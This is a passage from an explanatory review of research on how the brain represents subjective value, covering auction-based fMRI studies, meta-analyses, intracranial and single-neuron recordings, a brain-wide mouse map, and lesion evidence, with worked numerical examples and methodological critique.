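Under these rules, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 2 euros to Ana, and the price is equally likely to be 0.50, 1.50, 2.50 or 3.50 euros. If she buys the bar, her gain is 2 euros minus the price.

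| Ana's bid | Price 0.50 | Price 1.50 | Price 2.50 | Price 3.50 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | +1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 euros | +1.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 euros | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.375 |

Because the dice set the price, bidding below 2 euros never makes the bar cheaper and only makes Ana miss purchases she would have been glad of. Bidding above 2 euros only adds purchases at more than 2 euros, which she would regret. The same holds for other sets of prices. If every price from 0 to 4 euros is equally likely, a bid of *b* for an item worth *v* earns an average of (*vb* − *b*²/2)/4 euros, which is greatest when *b* = *v*.

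But bidders have little incentive to be exact. By the same formula, if Ana bids 1.80 euros for her 2-euro bar, she loses only half a cent on average. Newton-Fenner and colleagues add that truthful bidding is not always best when the item for sale is a lottery.

### From bids to a brain map

The participant also sees the items in a scanner, and bids either there or in a separate session. The researcher enters the bids as the subjective values in the standard voxel-by-voxel regression. If a voxel's signal changes by 0.10 per cent for a snack worth nothing to the participant, 0.14 per cent for one worth 2 euros and 0.18 per cent for one worth 4 euros, β is 0.02 per cent per euro.

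Each participant contributes one β for every voxel, and the researcher tests whether each voxel's average β across participants differs from zero. Coloured patches on the published map mark the voxels where it does so reliably. The rest of the brain may have been just as active during the experiment, but without its activity rising and falling with the bids.

Newton-Fenner and colleagues credit a 2007 experiment by Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel with much of the auction's popularity in brain research. The 19 participants bid in the scanner, and activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose with their bids.

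### Where the meta-analyses agree

Nineteen participants was a normal sample size for the time. *The valuation system* (2013), by Bartra, McGuire and Kable, pooled 206 studies of subjective value with a total of 3,857 participants, and the median study had 17. Papers in this field usually report the coordinates of the points where an effect is strongest. Bartra and colleagues drew a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres around each of these peaks, then calculated the percentage of studies whose spheres covered each point in the brain. They compared the result with thousands of simulations that scattered the peaks at random. The method measures how consistently studies report a location, not how strong the effect is there.

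Brain imaging studies show two patterns. In the anterior insula and the upper middle part of the frontal lobe, some studies reported more activity for better outcomes and others reported more for worse ones. Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether rewards or penalties were at stake. Activity in the insula rose with the size of both, as we would expect if it followed salience, meaning how important an outcome is, whether good or bad. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value. Of the 200 studies that reported such a rise anywhere in the brain, 112 reported a peak in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that reported activity falling as value rose, 12 reported a peak there.

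Bartra and colleagues then looked for areas that met five conditions. More studies had to report activity rising with value than falling. The rise had to appear both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and both for money and for other rewards such as juice, music or attractive faces. Two areas met all five conditions, one in the vmPFC and one in the ventral striatum, each roughly 4 cubic centimetres in volume.

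This is good evidence for a value signal that doesn't depend on the kind of reward, but the studies agree less closely than the summary suggests. Only 23.5 per cent of the 200 studies had a peak within 10 millimetres of the most consistent point in the vmPFC. The figure of 112 studies is for a much larger area of 57 cubic centimetres. Strict thresholds, the loss of signal near the sinuses and real differences between tasks could each explain many of the missing peaks. Peaks in the vmPFC were more common when people were making a decision (22 of 27 studies) than when they received an outcome (72 of 140).

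Clithero and Rangel's *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* was more selective. It included only studies in which activity varied with value by degrees, 81 in all, and left out those that merely compared high value with low value. The vmPFC and ventral striatum again stood out, along with the posterior cingulate cortex, the rear part of the band of cortex whose front is the ACC. Smaller clusters appeared in the left OFC and the left thalamus.

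They also pooled complete statistical maps from 16 experiments, which include weak effects that papers leave out of their lists of peaks. This analysis confirmed that activity in the vmPFC and posterior cingulate tracks value, but the evidence for the ventral striatum was less clear. Rangel was an author on all 16 experiments, so the analysis is not an independent check on that group's findings.

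Newton-Fenner and colleagues suspected that earlier reviews had not separated what a thing is worth from how pleasant it is to receive, so they included only studies that used the auction. They found 24 such studies, with 731 participants in total. Seventeen of the studies contributed to a cluster in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that extended into the anterior cingulate cortex, and four to six contributed to each of the other clusters.

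| Meta-analysis | Studies | Areas where activity rises with value |
|---|---|---|
| Bartra and colleagues | 206 | vmPFC, ventral striatum, posterior cingulate; also the anterior insula, but with a mixed pattern |
| Clithero and Rangel | 81 | vmPFC, ventral striatum, posterior cingulate, left OFC, left thalamus |
| Newton-Fenner and colleagues | 24 | vmPFC and adjoining ACC, ventral striatum, right dlPFC, right inferior frontal gyrus, right anterior insula |

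The vmPFC and ventral striatum appear in all three, and also in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, which covers choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. There, 62.5 per cent of studies had a value-related peak near the same point in the striatum. However, the meta-analyses are not independent, because seven of the 24 auction studies are also among Clithero and Rangel's 81.

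The areas that appear only in the auction studies may have more to do with bidding than with value. The dlPFC and the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, showed up more in the 16 studies where people bid inside the scanner than in the 8 where they bid outside it. Newton-Fenner and colleagues suggest that these areas restrain people while they bid. Only the left vmPFC and the neighbouring left OFC appeared in both groups. Activity in the insula may follow salience, which studies cannot distinguish from value when bids start at zero.

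### Separating value from salience

Litt and colleagues had separated value from saliency using liked and disliked foods. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017) did this with several kinds of reward and punishment. Eighteen people saw shapes that predicted winning money, seeing pictures of pleasant faces, losing money or getting an electric shock to the ankle. Each outcome had four levels, and participants rated each shape from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant).

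The researchers measured value by the rating and salience by the rating's squared distance from the midpoint, 5. A severe shock rated 1 and a large prize rated 9 therefore differ in value by 8 points but have the same salience, 16.

Activity in the vmPFC tracked value but not salience, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked both. Activity in the anterior insula and part of the ACC tracked salience. This supports the idea that the vmPFC specialises in value, but the result came from an analysis restricted to areas identified in an earlier meta-analysis. When Zhang and colleagues searched the whole brain, which requires a stricter threshold, they found that activity in the outer part of the OFC and part of the left parietal cortex tracked value.

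### Whether different goods share a code

Even if activity in one area rises with the value of both food and money, the brain might not be using a common scale there. Each voxel in a scan contains many neurons. One group could respond to the value of food and another group in the same voxel to the value of money, and the scanner would record much the same total as if the same neurons responded to both.

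Pattern analysis can sometimes tell these cases apart, because it uses differences between voxels. Suppose an area has two voxels, each with a signal of 2 for anything the person does not want. A desirable food raises the first voxel to 4, and a desirable mug raises the second to 4. The average rises from 2 to 3 either way, so the standard analysis finds the same value signal for both. But a classifier trained on the foods will rely on the first voxel, so it will classify every mug as undesirable. If a classifier trained only on foods can identify desirable mugs, the two kinds of goods must share at least part of their code.

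One experiment in Newton-Fenner and colleagues' meta-analysis applied this test. Thirteen people bid for foods, sums of money and trinkets, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell high bids from low ones. They first removed the overall rise in activity, so that the classifier could use only the pattern. In an upper part of the vmPFC, a classifier trained on any one category could predict bids in either of the others. Lower down, in the middle part of the OFC, some patterns predicted the value of only one category. Those for food lay towards the back and those for trinkets further forward. Clithero and Rangel found a similar arrangement across studies, with the effects of food further back in the vmPFC and those of money further forward.

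This is some of the best imaging evidence for a common currency, although it is not very strong statistically. Participants had to press a button for every bid except zero, so the classifier might have detected the preparation of a movement. The shared pattern remained when the researchers left out the zero bids, but only at a more lenient threshold. It also appeared in an older dataset in which people responded on every trial. A classifier that distinguishes high from low value shows only that the categories share a rough ordering, whereas on a common scale, a snack and a mug that are each worth 2 euros should produce the same value signal.

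Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, came closer to testing this by comparing single items with bundles of two. They scanned 14 people over three days, with more than 900 trials each. People usually valued a bundle at less than the sum of its two items' values. Under the simplest formula in the paper, a bundle of two $4 items is worth about $6.70.

In several areas on the upper and outer sides of the frontal lobe, a decoder trained on single items could predict the value of bundles, and one trained on bundles could predict the value of single items. In the vmPFC and OFC, only the decoder trained on single items generalized in this way. So a value code that generalizes across items and bundles is not unique to the vmPFC, which fits Hunt and Hayden's view that many areas take part in choosing.

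Cross and colleagues also found that the vmPFC's overall activity depended on how an option compared with others of its type. Participants bid an average of $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a bundle of two, so a value of $4 was above average for a single food but below average for a bundle. The vmPFC signal followed this relative value more closely than the dollar value. The two types of trial came in random order, so the adjustment must have been almost immediate.

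A relative signal would still be enough to choose between two bundles. But someone choosing between a single item and a bundle would need to convert both to the same scale, and these results do not show whether or where the brain does that. The results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the common-currency theory, in which a good's value does not depend on the alternatives.

Vickery, Chun and Lee (2011), in *Ubiquity and specificity of reinforcement signals throughout the human brain*, scanned people playing simple games such as rock-paper-scissors against a computer. Using pattern analysis, they could decode whether a player had won or lost from nearly every part of the brain. The study tracked wins and losses rather than preferences, but if information about reward is present almost everywhere, finding it in the vmPFC does little to show that the vmPFC is special.

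### How the brain combines features

Most things people choose between have several features, which the brain has to combine. According to the attribute-integration theory, it first values each feature separately and then adds up the values, much as Ana's value unit adds bitterness and fragrance. In support, Cross and colleagues cite studies in which the outer part of the OFC represents an item's features and its activity varies with activity in the vmPFC.

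de Berker, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Value from Quality and Quantity in Human Decision-Making*, used gift cards to separate two features. The quality of a card was how much the person valued each pound that they could spend at that shop, and its quantity was the number of pounds on the card. An auction beforehand supplied the quality. If someone's bids rise by 80 pence for every extra pound on a bookshop card but by only 40 pence for a shoe-shop card, the bookshop card has twice the quality. An extra 5 pounds then adds 4 pounds of value to one card and 2 pounds to the other.

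An area that combines quality and quantity should respond more strongly to changes in quantity when quality is high. In the 25 people scanned, activity in the inferior frontal gyrus varied with quality, and activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that also responds to numbers, varied with quantity. Only the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) responded to quality, quantity and their combination.

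The features and the total appeared in different places, as the theory predicts, but the total appeared in the ACC rather than the vmPFC. To find an area that responded to all three, de Berker and colleagues overlaid three maps, each with a lenient threshold, which makes the exact location less certain. They also selected participants whose bids were consistent and who clearly preferred some shops to others. People with vaguer preferences might combine the features differently, or not at all.

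The value of a whole is not always the sum of the values of its features. Milk improves coffee and ruins lemon tea, so it does not add a fixed amount to the value of a drink. In *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Assessing "the Value of the Whole"*, Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021) taught people the values of invented objects. Sometimes each feature had its own value, and sometimes the value depended on how the features went together. The vmPFC and the perirhinal cortex, an area of the temporal lobe involved in recognising objects, were more active when the value depended on the combination. The vmPFC may therefore have a narrower role than computing all value, and matter most when the features cannot simply be added up.

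People may also compare options feature by feature, without working out a total value for each. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, fitted models of both strategies to each person's choices. Activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy best explained that person's behaviour. In someone who compares coffee and tea first on price and then on taste, a "value signal" in the striatum may not represent the total value of either drink.

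### Choosing the worst

In nearly all of these experiments, people try to get what they like best, so a signal that seems to track how much they like an option could instead track how well the option suits the task. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difference with a castaway who has to burn a chair to keep warm and should pick a wooden one even if a metal one would be nicer to sit on.

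*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward value from goal congruency by changing the instructions. Thirty people in a scanner saw sets of four products they had already rated. In some blocks they chose the best product and in others the worst.

If four items are rated 9, 6, 6 and 3, the best is 4 points above the average of the rest, and the worst is 4 points below the average of the rest. A signal for the relative reward of the chosen item should therefore be high when someone is choosing the best and low when they are choosing the worst, while a signal for how well the chosen item meets the goal should be equally high in both cases.

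Activity in the areas that Bartra and colleagues had identified varied with the goal. Once the goal was taken into account, there was no detectable signal for the relative reward of the chosen item. Reaction times also varied with the goal. People chose the best item faster when all four items were good, but chose the worst item faster when all four were bad. The choices in the scanner were hypothetical, but reaction times followed the same pattern in a later experiment with real products.

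Someone asked to pick the ugliest mug does not prefer the mug they correctly pick. If activity in the value areas is high because that mug is the right answer, the activity reflects the choice the person is about to make rather than their lasting ranking of mugs.

However, the same areas also followed how good the four products were overall, whatever the instructions. Defenders of the value account can reasonably argue that these areas carry both kinds of information, and that the brain has to represent how much a person likes each product in order to identify the one they like least. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* gives them some further support. In that study, patterns in the vmPFC predicted an option's overall value equally accurately when people pursued different goals. But the study is a weaker test than Frömer and colleagues'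 because those goals changed which features people cared about, without requiring anyone to choose what they disliked.

### From "active" to "located here"

A reverse inference concludes from activity in a brain area that a particular mental process was taking place. The inference is weaker the more often the area is active for other reasons. Suppose an area is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve valuing things and 40 per cent of tasks that do not. If a fifth of all tasks involve valuing, then out of 100 tasks the area will be active in 16 that involve valuing and 32 that do not, so valuation will be taking place in only a third of the tasks in which the area is active. Meta-analyses of value studies can estimate how often an area is active during valuation, but they cannot show how often it is active during other tasks.

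For the vmPFC, the second percentage is probably not small. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, pooled 466 experiments and found that the value areas overlap considerably with the default mode network in the central vmPFC and the posterior cingulate. Activity in this network typically falls when people turn to a demanding task. vmPFC activity while someone looks at an advertisement is therefore poor evidence that they want the product.

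Defenders can reply that the auction studies measure value first and then look for activity that rises with it, and that there is no obvious reason why daydreaming should increase with every extra euro someone would pay. This is a good answer for daydreaming, but it is less convincing for things that do tend to increase with bids, such as confidence or attention, which Hayden and Niv stress. One of the auction studies found that activity in the vmPFC also tracked how confident people were in their choices.

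A strict threshold can hide real effects. With 17 participants and a common threshold of p < 0.001 at each voxel, the average β must be about 0.9 times the standard deviation between people for a voxel to count. An area with a real but moderate effect will usually miss this threshold. In Clithero and Rangel's meta-analysis, the amygdala, a structure in the temporal lobe often linked to emotion, missed the main threshold but passed a more lenient one.

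The results also depend on who analyses the data. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about gains and losses, and no two teams analysed the data the same way.

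Eighty-four per cent of teams reported a significant result for the hypothesis that, in one of the two groups of participants, activity in the vmPFC falls as the possible loss grows. Only about 6 per cent did so for each of three hypotheses about the amygdala. Between 21 and 37 per cent reported an effect for each of the other five hypotheses, which included the prediction that activity in the vmPFC rises with the possible gain. That prediction is close to the central claim of the common-currency account. Someone who read only one team's paper could easily have misjudged how secure the finding was.

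But many of the teams that disagreed had similar maps before they applied their thresholds, and combining the maps gave a significant consensus about which areas were active. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which threshold to use. This helps the defenders, since a meta-analysis depends less on any one team's decisions. It also makes it harder to argue from a single negative result that an area plays no part in valuation.

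Direct replication is another answer to doubts about flexible analysis. *Can we have a second helping?* repeated an earlier experiment on self-control and food, using a plan published in advance. Activity in the vmPFC again followed people's food choices, close to where the original study had found it, whether or not they exercised self-control. The striatum showed a similar effect, but only the vmPFC passed the stricter statistical threshold. The link with value was also stronger when people were deciding what to eat than when they were only rating the taste, so even this well-replicated signal depends partly on what the person is trying to do.

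## Recordings from neurons and implanted electrodes

Unlike brain scans, electrodes can show which cells produce a value signal and whether it appears before a choice or just after it. A fine electrode next to a neuron records, to within about a millisecond, its spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons affect one another. A larger electrode on the surface of the brain records the summed activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons with similarly precise timing.

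These recordings cover only part of the brain. They require surgery, so the subjects are laboratory animals or patients, usually people with epilepsy whose doctors have implanted electrodes to find where their seizures begin. The doctors choose the locations for medical reasons. Researchers can choose the locations in animals, but the animals may have practised the task for months, which could change how their brains perform it.

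### An exchange rate between juices

In 2006, Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the experiment that did most to inspire the good-based model. They recorded from single neurons in the OFC while monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices.

The choices show how much one juice is worth relative to the other. Suppose a monkey can have either one drop of grape juice or one or more drops of apple juice. It nearly always takes the grape juice over one or two drops of apple, takes each equally often when there are three drops of apple, and nearly always takes the apple juice when there are four or more. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to this monkey, so it has a value of 3 if a drop of apple has a value of 1.

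With this exchange rate, researchers can separate value from volume. A neuron that follows volume should respond more to three drops of apple than to one drop of grape, while a neuron that follows value should respond equally to both. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of OFC neurons found in such experiments. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells follow the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells follow which juice that is. For the monkey in the example, they would follow these quantities:

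| Offer | Juice taken | Offer value of grape | Offer value of apple | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 3 | 1 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | Apple | 3 | 5 | 5 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 5 apple | Grape | 6 | 5 | 6 | Grape |

An offer value cell for grape responds equally in the first two rows, although the monkey chooses the grape juice only in the first. The monkey needs the offer values to make its decision, and the chosen juice is the result. The OFC has signals for both, which suggests that the comparison happens there, and weak electrical stimulation of the area does disrupt the comparison.

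These cells responded in the same way whatever movement the monkey made to get the juice, as the good-based model requires. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* tested this again in the same part of the OFC. More than half of the neurons responded differently to different juices, but their responses did not depend on the direction of the monkey's eye movement.

*Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports recordings from two neighbouring areas, the OFC and the upper part of the ACC, in the same monkeys performing the same task, in which juices took more or less effort to obtain. The proportion of neurons that responded to the task was almost the same in both areas, but only the OFC represented the values of the offers, adjusted for effort, and only the ACC represented the direction of the eye movement. This supports a division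 of labour between the areas, although it conflicts with the studies Petracca cites, in which the ACC rather than the OFC combined value with the demands of the action.

Offer value cells adapt to the range of values available, so their firing rates alone do not determine a preference. Suppose the cells for each juice fire 20 times a second for the highest value of that juice on offer in the session, and proportionally less for lower values. If both juices range up to a value of 6, one drop of grape (value 3) produces 10 spikes a second and two drops of apple (value 2) produce about 7. If the experimenter then stops offering more than two drops of apple, two drops will produce 20 spikes a second. A monkey that took the juice whose cells fired faster would now switch to apple.

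*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that monkeys' preferences do not switch in this way when the range changes, and concluded that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. So the monkey's preference for a drop of grape over two drops of apple depends partly on how other neurons weight the two signals, as Ana's preference for coffee depends on her connection weights. Those other neurons could also be in the OFC, so this does not show that the preference depends on connections between regions.

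### Electrodes on the human OFC

For *Encoding of Multiple Reward-Related Computations in Transient and Sustained High-Frequency Activity* (2018), Saez, Lin and colleagues recorded from 192 electrodes on the OFC of 10 epilepsy patients. In each of 200 rounds, the patients chose between a sure prize and a gamble that might pay more. The researchers analysed signals at 70 to 200 cycles per second, which mostly reflect the activity of neurons near the electrode.

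Gambles let researchers separate signals that often occur together. The risk of a gamble, measured as the variance of its payoff, is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of winning. Risk is therefore highest when *p* is 0.5, while the expected payoff rises steadily with *p*. At some electrodes, activity rose and fell with risk. At others, it followed the value of the chosen option, whether the gamble had won, or regret, measured as the extra money the patient would have received from the other option. Signals about the options appeared roughly half a second after the options did.

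Activity did not vary with whether the patient responded to the left or the right, which fits the monkey results. Different functions also did not map clearly to different parts of the OFC. About two thirds of the electrodes picked up at least two of four kinds of signal: current choice, current outcome, previous choice and previous outcome.

Human scans mostly find value signals in the part of the OFC near the midline, which overlaps the vmPFC, while recordings from monkeys mostly find them further out, in the central OFC. Saez and colleagues, using electrodes implanted in people, found them about equally often in both places. They suggest that scanners miss the central signals because of distortion from the nearby sinuses. The vmPFC may therefore be prominent in human imaging partly because scanners work better there.

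Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so gambles reveal attitudes to risk but little about people's tastes. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* used foods instead. In 20 patients with a total of 166 electrode contacts in the OFC, high-frequency activity varied with how much each person valued each food.

### Choices across the human brain

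Recordings from the OFC alone cannot show whether the same information is present elsewhere. In *Distributed Intracranial Activity Underlying Human Decision-making Behavior*, Overton, Moxon and colleagues (2025) used a similar gambling task with electrodes in many regions, including the OFC, the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus. In a news report on the study, *Surprisingly widespread brain activity supports economic decision-making, new study finds*, Dolan (2025) writes that 34 patients took part and 20 of them provided usable data, from more than 1,000 electrodes.

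The OFC was especially sensitive to risk, while activity in the postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that receives touch signals from the body, reflected which side of the screen the patient chose. Signals for risk and for the probability of winning appeared first and were spread unevenly across regions. The signal for whether the patient chose the safe or risky option appeared later, in every region examined. *Multi-areal neural dynamics encode human decision making*, an earlier version of the work, decoded individual choices from activity across these regions.

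Risk was concentrated in the OFC, so the regions do not all do the same work. But the choice appeared everywhere, which would not be necessary if a single region computed value and made the decision. *Temporally organized representations of reward and risk in the human brain* found that the expected value of a reward could be decoded from several regions at the same time, so information about value may be more widespread than Overton and colleagues' results suggest.

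Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, recorded single neurons in nine patients as they chose between 10 dollars later and a smaller sum immediately. People differ in how much they value the delayed money. Someone who is indifferent between 6 dollars now and 10 dollars in a month values the delayed money at 6 dollars, while a more patient person might value it at 9. The patients took longer to decide when they valued the two options within about a dollar of each other.

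The researchers isolated 193 neurons and trained decoders to predict whether a patient was about to take the immediate or the delayed money.

| Region | Neurons recorded | Average accuracy of one choice-predicting neuron | Accuracy of those neurons combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFC | 50 | 60% | 78% |
| Amygdala | 68 | 58% | 73% |
| Hippocampus | 75 | 59% | 74% |

Single neurons predicted choice only slightly better than chance, and combining them improved accuracy considerably. But these figures may overstate the decoders' accuracy, because each combined decoder used only neurons already shown to predict choice, each at the moment when it did so best. Each combined decoder also pooled neurons from different patients, so the 78 per cent figure does not show how accurately a choice could be predicted from one person's OFC.

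Gill and colleagues then compared patient and impatient participants. Decoders using hippocampal neurons were more accurate in the patient group, while those using amygdala neurons were more accurate in the impatient group. When the researchers analyzed hippocampal neurons singly instead of combining them, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The decoder results are unusual evidence linking neurons to a lasting difference in preference, but with nine participants, they could easily reflect other differences between the groups.

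Another set of recordings challenges the vmPFC's central role. *Neurons in human pre-supplementary motor area encode key computations for value-based choice* compared single neurons in the vmPFC, the ACC and the pre-supplementary motor area, a region on the inner face of the frontal lobe that helps plan movements. Only neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area combined the features of each option into an overall value and then signaled the decision. Signals about the chosen option were especially prominent in the vmPFC, but they came after the decision.

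If that is typical, some of the value signals that scanners detect in the vmPFC may come after choices rather than produce them. The blood response that scanners measure is too slow to distinguish the two easily. But the electrodes sampled a tiny fraction of each area, so neurons that combine values could exist elsewhere in the vmPFC.

### Wavering before a gamble

Most of these analyses average over many choices, which hides what happens during any one of them. Peters, Roadarmel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics encoding risky choices during deliberation reveal separate choice subspaces*, followed single decisions between a gamble and a safe bet. They treated the activity at all of a patient's electrodes as one point that moves through a space with many dimensions as the activity changes.

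The point tended towards one of two parts of the space, one associated with gambling and the other with the safe bet. Early in a decision it jumped rapidly between them. As the choice approached, it settled in the part that matched what the patient then chose. Peters and colleagues interpret this as the brain accumulating evidence for each option until one prevails.

They could decode choices very accurately from this movement, but only if the gamble involved some risk. When a win or a loss was certain, accuracy fell to chance. The decoder was therefore unlikely to be merely detecting that patients were preparing to press a button, since they also had to press one when the outcome was certain.

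The result does not show that deliberation needs the whole network. The method detects patterns across all the electrodes together, so it could find the same two states if deliberation happened in one region and activity in the others followed.

### A map of the mouse brain

A mouse's brain is small enough for researchers to sample almost all of it. In September 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that standardises experiments across many laboratories, published *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports recordings from 139 mice, made in 12 laboratories with 699 Neuropixels probes, which are thin needles with many recording sites.

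The recordings yielded 621,733 units, each of which may be one neuron or several that the software could not separate. Of these, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons. The recordings covered 279 brain areas, which make up 95 per cent of the mouse brain's volume according to the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025).

In the task, a striped image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drink of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. Sometimes the image was too faint to see, and the mouse had to guess its side from where recent images had appeared. Overall, the mice were right about 81 per cent of the time.

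In this perceptual task, every trial has a correct answer, all the mice want the same reward, and none of them has to weigh one good against another. The map therefore provides evidence about how a brain makes a choice and registers a reward, but only indirect evidence about preferences.

The main analysis covered the 201 regions with enough well-isolated neurons. Angelaki and colleagues first tried to decode each aspect of the task from each region. But decoding can give misleading results when two aspects are correlated. The mice were right 81 per cent of the time, so a neuron that responded only to the side of the image would also predict the choice about 81 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on single neurons, comparing trials that differed in one aspect but not in the others.

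| Signal | Regions where decoding worked | Regions that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the image | 40 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Direction of the choice | 172 of 201 | 120 of 201 |
| Reward or error | 198 of 201 | 193 of 201 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 | Not tested |

Information about the image was fairly localised, while information about choice and reward was found nearly everywhere in the brain. Choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in the cortex. But only about 4 per cent of neurons passed the stricter test for choice, so a region can carry a signal even when most of its neurons do not. Everything related to the task accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in brain activity.

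### When many regions carry the same signal

The brain uses the information in a region to make a choice only if changing that information would change the choice. Researchers may therefore be able to decode a choice from a region that does not compute it.

Saez and colleagues' results show that information found in a brain region's activity does not necessarily guide choices. Electrodes on the OFC recorded activity that carried information about the previous round, such as whether the gamble had won, for more than a second at a time. Yet the previous round had no detectable effect on what patients chose next. The brain might keep such information in case the odds change, or the information might affect how people feel.

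A signal might also be widespread because of movement. A mouse that earns water licks it up, and Angelaki and colleagues could not separate the neural response to reward from the response to licking. After a reward, activity in many regions rose and fell about 10 times a second, closely following the licks. The researchers suggest comparing activity during the same licks when the mouse is thirsty and after it has drunk its fill, when the water is worth less to it.

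Their choice signals are less open to this objection because they come only from the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, so they cannot be sensations caused by turning it. They could still reflect preparation for the turn, since choosing left and preparing to turn left always go together in this task. The juice experiments avoid this problem because the same juice can appear on either side.

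General arousal cannot explain how neurons predict whether a mouse will turn left or right, because being more alert does not make a mouse favor one side. Arousal is a more plausible explanation when one option is more exciting than the other. Dolan reports that high-frequency activity rose in many regions when patients made a decision, especially when they chose the safe bet. A change in alertness could produce a similar rise across the brain, but it could not as easily explain why the OFC carried information about risk and the postcentral gyrus carried information about the side chosen.

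The hardest alternative to rule out is that one region makes the choice and the others receive copies of it. Suppose one region decides between coffee and tea and sends the result, +1 for coffee or −1 for tea, to nine others, each of which adds its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who guessed "coffee" whenever a region's signal was above zero would be right about 84 per cent of the time in each of the nine. The researcher would find the choice in all ten regions, even though only one made it.

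Timing can help to identify whether a signal in one brain region came from another. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and part of the striatum of rats responded to very similar features of the task, but the choice signal appeared in the OFC first. We would expect this order if the OFC sent the signal to the striatum, but a third region could also have sent it to both with different delays.

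In the mouse map, some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex. Signals travel quickly between regions, so this timing does not show that the choice formed independently in each. Information about the image, for example, appeared in the primary visual cortex only about 8 milliseconds after it appeared in the part of the thalamus that relays it. Statistical tests on regions recorded together suggested that most influences ran in both directions, as Hunt and Hayden's account predicts, but an unrecorded source could make these results misleading too.

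Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems support the behaviour. That conclusion is too strong if "support" means that the behaviour depends on those systems. They cite experiments in which silencing regions thought to take part in decisions sometimes left the animals' choices much as before. Those regions may have held only copies of signals from elsewhere, or other regions may have done the same work and taken over. Recordings made before the silencing could have looked the same under either explanation.

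## Brain damage, stimulation and neurofeedback

Silencing brain regions one at a time can help show which region produces a choice and which only receive signals about it. A coffee drinker's order would change or become erratic if the region that produces the choice were silenced, but not if the silenced region only received those signals.

Researchers can also randomize when they intervene. If a computer switches on an electric current during a random half of a monkey's choices, the monkey's thirst, attention and arousal will on average be the same with and without the current. A reliable difference in its choices must then come from the current rather than from these other factors, which could explain a correlation between brain activity and choice.

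The results of interventions can still be misleading. Losing a region that contributes to preferences may leave choices unchanged because other regions compensate, especially in patients, whose brains may have had years to adapt. Damage or a strong current can also affect fibres of passage, nerve fibres that run through a region on their way between others, so choices may change even though the region's own neurons had no part in them.

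Brain damage removes a region and its connections together. Yu (2018) points out in *The Role Of The Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex In Value-Based Decision-Making* that in studies of patients, "vmPFC" often also covers the central and outer orbitofrontal cortex and the white matter (nerve fibres). Below, "ventromedial damage" means damage to this larger area. The area is densely connected to the amygdala and hippocampus and sends output to the ventral striatum. If a patient's choices change, the cause could be the lost neurons or the severed connections.

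### Patients who contradict themselves

An early case report described a patient with ventromedial damage who could hardly make everyday decisions. But everyday decisions involve risk, delay and other people, so difficulty with them does not necessarily mean difficulty assigning value. In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested simpler choices by showing people pairs of foods, colours or famous people and asking which they preferred. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than others to make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 2011, Camille and colleagues offered patients real snacks in varying amounts, and found choices that did not fit with maximising any consistent value.

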